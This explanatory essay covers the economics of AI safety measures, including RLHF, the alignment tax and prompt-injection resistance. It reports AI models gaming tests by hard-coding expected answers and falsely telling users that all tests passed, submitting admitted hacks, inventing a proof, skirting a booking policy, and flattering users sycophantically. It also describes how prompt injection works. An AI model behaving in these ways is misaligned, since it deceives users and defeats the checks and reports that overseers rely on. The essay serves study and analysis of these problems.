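# Which AI safety measures developers adopt out of self-interest, and which need rules, liability or agreements

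## What decides whether a developer adopts a safety measure?

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from its systems less likely or less severe, from changing a training method to delaying a release. Some measures also make the system a better product, and companies adopt those like any other improvement. Others raise costs, slow development or drive away customers, and mostly protect people who neither built nor bought the system. Economists have long studied the same divide in the safety of ordinary products. Writers on AI governance use economists' tools to explain which measures companies adopt voluntarily and which they adopt only when a law, a court or an agreement with rivals requires it.

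### The developers and their safety measures

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading three. These companies sell access to models that answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks for users.

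Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed details of its business in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The customers it most needs are large businesses, and it treats individual users as the way to reach them, since people who like Claude then ask for it at work. Two business clients bring in about a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that most of the income depends on how much customers use the models, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. A safety measure that drives users away therefore reduces income without reducing those fixed costs.

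Safety measures begin in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A developer can place filters around the finished model (automated classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers), monitor its use, and check who the customers are. Testers look for dangerous capabilities before the developer decides whether to release the model. Security staff guard it against theft, including by the company's own employees. A developer can also delay a release, which is the bluntest measure. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count a willingness to postpone a release or abandon a project as part of developing AI responsibly.

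### The alignment tax

A developer usually gives something up by building a safer system. Researchers call this sacrifice the alignment tax, where "alignment" means making an AI system do what people intend. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* says the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and was popularised by Paul Christiano, both early researchers on the risks of advanced AI. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus any performance it loses. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If the tax were at its maximum, alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, and the only choice would be an unaligned system or none. Christiano, as LessWrong summarises him,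 distinguishes two responses to a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from his time at OpenAI that was in circulation by January 2023, divides the tax by what the developer loses:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike converts it into computing power. If the safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one in order to match the unaligned model, it needs twice the computing power for each request, which is a tax of 100 percent.
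- A development tax is the spending on researchers, computing and human raters. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained with RLHF to follow instructions, Leike's "pretty rough" guess was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's own development cost.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the wait while the developer aligns the model, during which it earns nothing from customers who would have paid for the unaligned one.

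AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly sorts alignment proposals by whether they can compete on date, cost and performance. The size of the alignment tax matters most when many developers have to adopt a method. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats low overhead in training cost and performance as a precondition for such widespread adoption.

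The tax was negative for most uses of InstructGPT, but some later writing assumes that it is always positive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a burden in computing and time that slows development, and reports a common view that safety and capability are substitutes, so a developer gets more of one only by giving up some of the other. That description fits a delayed release well enough, but not InstructGPT.

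InstructGPT is an example of performance-enhancing safety, meaning safety work that also makes the system more useful or cheaper to run. Human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model had worked examples in its prompt. The training lowered scores on some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI recovered most of that loss by mixing the original training data back in. Leike cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate work.

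Other progress provides the same protection with less work. OpenAI took about nine months to collect human judgements, train GPT-3 on them and check the result. By the time of Leike's post, the company could get a "pretty good" model in three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last indefinitely, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

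An effectiveness gain is more protection for the same spending. Debate, a research approach that Delaney and colleagues describe, aims to provide one. Two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides between them. If it works, the judge catches more errors per hour than without it. Running the second copy takes extra computing power, so debate counts as an effectiveness gain only where the judge's time is the main expense.

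### The incentives on a developer

Askell and colleagues use the economics of product safety to explain why a company would accept the burden of a safety measure. They start with the simplified case in which the company and its customers both know how safe the product is. Customers then refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. Safety failures also damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators again next year therefore has reason to invest in safety now.

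Anthropic described most of these pressures to investors in its IPO filing. It warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and results, and that AI laws are changing quickly across jurisdictions, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It might also have to withdraw or retrain a model already in use "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, so the filing is good evidence that Anthropic recognises these incentives, but not of how much each one influences it.

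Companies' choice of research topics is another indication, though a rough one. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the three leading developers published between January 2022 and July 2024, and asked whether each line of work helped a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation or the usefulness of its products. RLHF does well on this test because it makes offensive answers less likely and helpful ones more likely. Of the 80 papers, 31 covered methods for improving human feedback. Only one covered "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them, and none covered the risks of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' incentives to work on either topic to grow much. The counts are incomplete because companies don't publish all their research.

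Adoption also depends on the convictions of the people involved. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a worst-case assumption, do not believe it, and worry that it can be self-fulfilling. Employees and founders care how their products affect other people, and that concern nearly always pushes towards more safety. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three leading developers. They still left values out of their analysis, because nobody can say how such values affect particular decisions, and because companies may follow profit more closely as the stakes rise.

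Anthropic's legal structure reflects its convictions. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). How far this structure leads Anthropic to adopt expensive safety measures is open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

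### Harm that falls on other people

Products often endanger people who did not buy them, which the textbook case leaves out. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. A harm or benefit to anyone other than the company and its customers is an externality, and a company tends to spend too little on preventing such harms because it does not pay for them. In AI, a developer of facial recognition may sincerely prefer a system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but if no court or regulator will hold it responsible for such misuse, the safeguards may cost it more than they return. Microsoft asked for regulation of the technology on these grounds.

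*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies the same distinction to alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how that affects others, and socially aligned if it also considers the welfare of everyone it affects. Customers have an obvious reason to pay for direct alignment but much less reason to pay for social alignment.

Askell and colleagues thought the usual incentives for safety were weaker in AI than in most industries for several reasons, including externalities. Customers cannot check whether a complex model is safe, just as passengers cannot check aviation software. Developers have trouble predicting failures, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety while believing it is enough. Regulating AI is difficult because regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology and companies can move to another country. There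 was also little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, though that has since changed.

A company cannot pay out more than it has, so it leaves any damage beyond that amount out of its calculations. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but their financial loss as shareholders is limited to the price of their shares.

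### The adoption condition

All of this fits into one comparison. A developer that looks only to its own profit adopts a safety measure when

**extra revenue + avoided harm the developer would itself have borne > cost of the measure + business lost to rivals**

or, in symbols, R + sH > C + B. Here H is the total expected harm that the measure prevents and s is the share of it that would have landed on the developer, through lawsuits, lost reputation or damage to its own operations. C covers development, running costs and lost time. Every term is an estimate that the developer makes in advance, and the estimates may lean one way: before anything has gone wrong, as *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes, the faster rival and the chance that the precaution was unnecessary are more salient than the accident.

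The last term, B, depends on what competitors do. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for models that other companies build into their software, because those customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, although he concedes that the products differed in other ways. A developer that delays can also lose the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce talent and customers who are reluctant to switch. Askell and colleagues point out that these advantages do not always exist. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so B may be smaller than a developer fears.

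Three cases with invented figures show how the condition works. In case A, customers pay more for the safer product. In case B, the measure prevents some harm to the developer itself, but customers leave for any rival that skips it. In case C, the measure prevents $500 million of expected harm, and the developer would have borne 5 percent of it. For simplicity, no customers leave in case C.

| $ million | Case A | Case B | Case C |
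|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoided harm to the developer | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost of the measure | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Business lost if rivals skip it | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Result if adopted alone | +30 | −25 | −25 |
| Result if all adopt | +30 | +15 | −25 |

In case A, the measure pays for a developer even if no rival adopts it, so no outside push is needed. In case B, it pays only if rivals adopt it too, so no developer will go first, though each would be $15 million better off if all of them did. Either an agreement among developers or a mandate, meaning a legal duty backed by penalties, could solve this by bringing B down to zero. For an agreement to work, each developer needs some trust that the others will keep to it. Askell and colleagues think such trust is one of five factors that make cooperation more likely.

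The measure in Case C loses the developer money even when every rival adopts it, although society gains $450 million. An agreement to adopt it would leave every signatory worse off, so at least one of the other terms has to change before developers gain from adopting it.

If courts or insurers made the developer bear more than 10 percent of the $500 million in harm, the harm it avoided by adopting the measure would exceed the $50 million cost. Negligence law makes a related comparison between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would have prevented. Even if the developer's share of the harm stayed the same, the measure would pay for itself if research or a subsidy brought its cost below $25 million.

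A penalty adds a term to the left-hand side, the fine that the developer avoids by complying. If the fine is certain, it has to exceed $25 million. If only one violation in four led to a fine, it would have to exceed $100 million. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes a graduated version called a Pigouvian tax, which is proportional to the externality. The developer would pay its system's revenue multiplied by a misalignment score between 0 and 1. On a product with $1 billion in revenue, a measure that lowered the score from 0.10 to 0.05 would save $50 million in tax, enough to make adoption worthwhile in case C. However, somebody would have to measure the score, and Askell and colleagues doubted that regulators could yet assess such risks reliably.

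The condition also shows which safety research a profit-seeking developer will value. In case C, cutting the measure's cost by a dollar is worth a dollar to the developer, while preventing another dollar of harm is worth five cents. For greater effectiveness alone to make the measure profitable, the harm prevented would have to more than double, to above $1 billion. Safety measures that improve performance add to revenue directly. If safety becomes cheaper, developers may use the saving to build something riskier, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes how competition could then cancel the benefit.

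Leaders' conviction has the same effect as making their company bear a larger share of the harm. In case C, the leaders would adopt the measure if they gave the $475 million of harm to outsiders just 6 percent of the weight they gave their own company's money.

A measure can move from one class to another as costs, buyers and laws change. If large business customers began to insist on the measure in case C and brought in $30 million of new revenue, it would pay for a developer to adopt it alone, with no change in the law. In case A, a competitor could enter the market with a less restricted product and take $40 million of business from any developer that kept the measure. The $30 million gain would then become a $10 million loss, and the measure would pay only if that competitor adopted it too.

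## Which safety advances have spread because they made products better?

RLHF, the training on human preferences that produced InstructGPT, is the clearest example of a safety technique that spread for commercial reasons. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. By January 2022, the InstructGPT models were the default in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models, according to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022).

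### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A separate model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
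3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. No human judged the answers in this step.

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. In the usual version, a Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions best fit the contractors' choices.

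OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data only about 72 percent of the time, and those of other contractors about 70 percent. A language model trained for too long against such a reward model learns to raise its score rather than give answers people prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured this at Anthropic by splitting the comparison data in half and building a reward model from each half. A language model was trained against one and checked with the other. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, but after that the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

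### Why InstructGPT sold

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from its own customers, so the results are unusually good evidence of what buyers wanted. Contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the source text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

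The training also took little computing power. The final stage for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' and researchers' time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models would be more cost-effective than training larger ones.

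The test scores that RLHF lowered were in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. To mix the original training data back in, the team changed what the last training step rewards. In simplified form, the model now maximised

**reward − β × drift from the starting model + γ × success at predicting ordinary text**

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The last term keeps the model practising its old task while it learns the new one. With this term InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. Raising β, which simply holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well: it gave up much of the reward and never fully restored the scores on the reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues went to this trouble partly because of the incentives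 on developers. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they wrote.

At Anthropic, the loss of ability from alignment training disappeared as models grew. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that modest alignment methods did not harm large models. Bai and colleagues then found that full RLHF considerably lowered small models' scores on standard tests, but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on nearly all of them. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code.

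### Helpfulness and harmlessness

RLHF trains a model towards whatever its raters reward, and a developer can reward several things at once. Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison between model answers. In one, people asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer so that training could discourage it. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both produced assistants that were helpful and much harder to talk into causing harm than models trained only for helpfulness.

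OpenAI's InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following customers' instructions, but it had no harmlessness training, as Bai and colleagues point out. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for something toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic.

The spread of RLHF is strong evidence that customers pay for models that follow instructions, but weaker evidence that they pay for models that refuse dangerous requests. Developers can train a model to follow instructions without training it to refuse. Anthropic still makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the safeguards, for its own tests. It has other reasons to add safeguards before selling a model, including its reputation and the law, but the InstructGPT comparison does not measure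 them.

### RLHF in 2026

RLHF has since become a routine part of building a language model, although humans now do less of the work. Anthropic's newest models still learn from preferences. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, and its *System Card* (2026) for the same model says that the company hires crowd workers for "preference selection". For Claude 4, a year earlier, Anthropic had combined human feedback with Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide the training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly available model, also describes training on pairs of answers ranked by preference. These are individual examples, and many developers reveal little about how they train their models, but none of them suggests that anyone has gone back to selling models without this kind of training.

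*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, traces a shift in the source of the scores, from human ratings towards feedback that AI systems generate. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this stage of training, still uses the name RLHF but collects no new human judgements. It takes its prompts from the data that Anthropic released with its 2022 paper and its scores from a freely available reward model. This cuts costs, because one developer's spending on human ratings saves another from paying for its own.

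Developers also use rewards that don't involve preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares RLHF with two alternatives. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests. For more open-ended work, an AI judge can mark an answer against a list of criteria. One well-known fault of human ratings is that they tend to teach models to flatter users, and automatic checks avoid this. However, a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the work.

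### Reward hacking in coding tools

Researchers call this reward hacking. In programming, it usually means writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Customers who used AI coding tools complained about it because such code fails when somebody relies on it. Since the fault harms paying customers, developers have a direct reason to fix it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, shows what customers were seeing. Testers asked models to write a function that calculates integrals, and deliberately put a wrong answer into one of the four tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the older model, wrote a correct solution, failed the faulty test, and then added code that recognised all four test questions and returned the expected answers. It reported to the user that the function was finished and all tests passed. Claude Opus 4 also added a special case, but disclosed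 it. When the testers added an instruction to write a general solution and report any faulty test, Opus 4 reported the mistake and left its solution unchanged, while Sonnet 3.7 still added code to pass the tests.

Anthropic has repeated this kind of measurement with later models, using programming tasks that models cannot pass without cheating. The 2026 figures below come from two summaries of its system cards: *Reward Hacking*, on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

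| Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The biggest improvement came between Sonnet 3.7 and the Claude 4 models. Anthropic investigated the older model's cheating while it trained the new ones, which fits the idea that it was responding to customers, though it was also studying the problem as a safety matter. Since then, cheating has fallen slowly when models aren't told to avoid it. The effect of telling them not to cheat has varied a lot, and on these figures Opus 4.6 obeyed that instruction less well than Opus 4 had nine months earlier. Anthropic may have changed the tasks between system cards, so small differences between years mean little. Anthropic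 first reported that Opus 4 cheated in 5 percent of cases when told not to, then found an error and raised the figure to 19 percent. The corrected card still describes a more than ninefold reduction, but the corrected figures give a reduction of slightly less than threefold.

These tasks are designed to elicit cheating, so the rates don't measure how often customers meet the problem in ordinary work. The tasks do show which kinds of cheating persisted. In one test, Opus 4 wrote "This is clearly a hack" beside its own workaround, tried a few alternatives and then submitted the workaround anyway. In another, it wrote code that checked which test was running and behaved differently for that test. The problem also occurs outside programming. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, a post to a forum for people who prove theorems with software, pointed out a case in which Opus 4 worked out that a theorem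 could not be true and then produced a plausible-looking solution to it.

Customers do not always object to a model that finds a way around the rules. In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to apply a policy against changing certain bookings, and it helped the customer by an indirect route the policy had not mentioned. The graders counted this as a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic as calling it the kind of creative problem solving that testers and customers had praised. More explicit wording in the policy stopped the behaviour. Commercial pressure is therefore better at discouraging shortcuts that cheat customers than shortcuts that help them get around someone else's rule, and it may even encourage the second kind.

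### Resistance to prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on models that read emails, web pages or documents while they work for a user. An attacker hides an instruction in the material, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. For example, an email that an assistant is asked to summarise might contain a hidden instruction to send the company's recent messages to a stranger. An instruction hidden in a web page can affect every assistant that reads the page.

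A business that gives an AI system access to its email exposes its own data, so it would presumably demand protection. Public evidence of that demand is mostly indirect. Anthropic calls the prevention of prompt injection one of its "highest priorities", and its system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model by name with competitors' models, which suggests that the company expects buyers to care. Anthropic could also lose some of the large business accounts it depends on after a serious theft through Claude. None of this shows how many buyers write protection into their contracts, or what they would pay for it.

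The measured improvement is large. Anthropic used a set of 1,130 attacks that had worked well against several models in a public competition. It developed the test with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and other model developers. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5 percent of cases and against Opus 5 in 2 percent. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the best result at 16.5 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20 percent. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, testing its own models without their additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some.

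A harder test used an automated attacker that had learned from its attempts on earlier models and could make 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios:

| Model (with extended reasoning) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 with added filters | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

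The right-hand column matters more to a company that attackers have singled out. Even with the filters, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, a persistent attacker succeeded in one scenario in ten. Real attackers usually have fewer chances, because they don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts may give them away.

It is harder to establish what customers lose in exchange, because Anthropic's figures for these programming tests include successful attacks but not legitimate tasks that the filters interrupted. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand and a long task involves reading 200 items. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent, so a filter that seems accurate on single items could still annoy someone who gives an AI system a day's work.

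Anthropic does publish how a related protection, training a model to refuse malicious programming requests, affects legitimate ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. In the tests for Opus 5 a month later, Sonnet 5 refused 92 percent of malicious requests and completed about 92 percent of legitimate ones, many of them sensitive, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Opus 5 refused 89 percent of the malicious requests and completed 99.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Customers doing honest security work would prefer Opus 5, even though it refuses slightly fewer malicious requests.

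### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It could help a bank that has to explain its decisions, or any company that wants to know why its system failed. The best-documented users so far are the model developers. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it used several interpretability methods as "practical tools" for investigating the model's behaviour before release. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to label.

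This use of interpretability, inside at least one leading company, may well pay for itself if it finds faults that would otherwise have reached customers. But it does not show that customers choose one model over another because its maker can see inside it, and there is no evidence here comparable to the preference figures for InstructGPT.

### AE Studio's case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, argues that researchers should deliberately look for more techniques like RLHF. It says enormous sums are pushing companies towards more capable AI, and that this will probably continue whatever safety researchers recommend. That pressure works against techniques that only reduce risk, but it favours techniques with a negative alignment tax, which also improve performance, because even a company with no interest in safety would need them to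 keep up. AE Studio therefore prefers a negative tax to a tax of zero. Its ideal is a method that removes the risk of human extinction and improves performance so much that nobody building advanced AI can do without it.

The company compares this to solar power, which cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and costs less than $0.30 today. Clean energy, once seen as a luxury, is now the cheapest option in many places. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable electricity for its lower and steadier costs.

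The comparison with solar power suggests that markets may not deliver safety by themselves. By AE Studio's own account, public policy and deliberate research spending helped make solar power cheap, and the company asks the American government to fund neglected alignment research in a similar way. Solar power also had an advantage that many safety measures lack, because it supplies the same electricity that customers were already buying from coal plants. Once its price fell far enough, it could replace coal. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe usually supplies nothing the customer was already buying. Making it cheaper helps, but the developer still needs a reason to pay the remaining cost.

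AE Studio's examples vary in how well they support the argument:

- **RLHF** fits best. Alignment researchers developed it for language models, and companies adopted it because the models became more useful. AE Studio itself says that concern about extinction was probably not the reason.
- **Process supervision** means rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. AE Studio points to OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times better than their predecessor on a difficult test of resistance to misuse. Critics replied that OpenAI had not confirmed using process supervision in o1, so the improvement may have had another cause.
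- **Prosocial AI** would build something like empathy into a system, so that it takes other people's interests into account as part of its own goals. This is a research proposal, and AE Studio presents it as one.

In a later essay, AE Studio lists ten research papers as further evidence. They show that certain methods worked in experiments, but not that developers put them into products. Four of the ten (on verification-guided reasoning, Critique Fine-Tuning, Step-KTO and *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*) are mainly about solving reasoning problems more accurately, not about safety. Aligner, a small model that corrects another model's answers, is a better example because its designers wanted answers to be less harmful as well as more helpful. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* is an odd choice because it starts from the finding that RLHF makes models forget some of their abilities, and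 looks for ways to limit the loss.

### Is it capability research under another name?

Several critics think "negative alignment tax" is a misleading label. If a technique makes a model more capable, they argue, it is capability research that also has a safety use. A developer could adopt the part that improves capability and leave out the rest. One critic suggests that telling RLHF raters to reward only helpfulness, and to ignore harm, would probably make the model even more capable. On this view, the part of RLHF that discourages harm always reduced capability, but the gains from rewarding helpfulness hid the loss. Anthropic's experience with purely helpful models supports the claim that the two parts can be separated.

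Another critic argues that a profitable alignment technique still costs a developer money if a different investment would have earned more. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a technique that brings in $12 million, when the same money spent on a larger model would have brought in $20 million. Choosing the technique costs the developer $8 million. AE Studio answers that an alignment technique may sometimes be the most cost-effective way to improve a model. InstructGPT is good evidence for this, because it did more for OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in model size, while using a small fraction of the computing.

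The most serious objection is that these advances may make the world less safe. RLHF made AI more profitable, which attracted more money and sped up development, and its polite answers may have hidden unsolved problems. Alignment research could also improve AI on average while a safe version of some future, much more powerful system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio accepts this last point, and agrees that companies may present ordinary capability work as safety. But if companies are going to build more powerful systems anyway, it would rather they used techniques that also make those systems safer. Someone who thinks that development could be slowed, or that RLHF brought dangerous systems much closer, has less reason to accept this argument.

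The disagreement matters for public funding, which AE Studio wants for this research. One critic asked whether a government could tell real alignment work from relabeled capability work. A funder could start by asking whether a company would lose the commercial benefit if it left the protection out. Training a coding model not to cheat on its tests passes this check, because the customer is paying for honest work. RLHF passes only partly, because a developer can train for helpfulness alone and keep most of what made InstructGPT popular.

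## Does what the market adopts lower the serious risks?

Developers adopt safety measures that help sell their products, but those measures don't necessarily reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system escaping its developer's control. A coding model that stops cheating on its tests is more useful to programmers, but it may still help someone design a pathogen. A measure lowers the serious risks only if it works against the failures that cause them, developers apply it to the systems where those failures could happen, and they don't cancel the benefit by taking more risk elsewhere.

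Customers can push developers to adopt measures that lower the serious risks only if they can tell which systems are safer and have a reason to prefer them.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

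User ratings probably contributed. OpenAI had added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during reinforcement learning. Other signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and the developer sets the weight of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings get 20 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 50 percent, the flattering answer does, by 7.5 to 6.5. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed its changes had weakened the main signal in this way. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

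The update did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the specialists who talk to each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the specialists' unease and released the update.

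OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, it had decided from user feedback and its own data that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good.

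Users' ratings of single answers rewarded the model for flattery, but their reaction to the full release helped end it. The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so obvious. A weaker bias towards agreement would have drawn fewer complaints, and there is some evidence that such a bias was common at the time.

### Experiments on flattering AI

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. The researchers ran the tests between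 March and August 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

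| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent better. After discussing their own conflicts, those who had talked to the flattering version trusted it more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Neither making the tone warmer or more neutral nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed how they judged the quarrel.

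In an earlier version of the study, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. This finding matters more for the market, because customers who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion have no reason to switch to a franker product.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem of sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require tests for it before release. Their evidence that sycophancy does harm is stronger than their evidence that it sells. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compared the flattering model with one that disapproved of whatever the user had done. Many people would prefer the flattering model to a disapproving one but not to a balanced adviser. Participants also reported their intentions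 after a single conversation, and those may be a poor guide to which service they would still pay for a year later.

### Test scores that reward guessing

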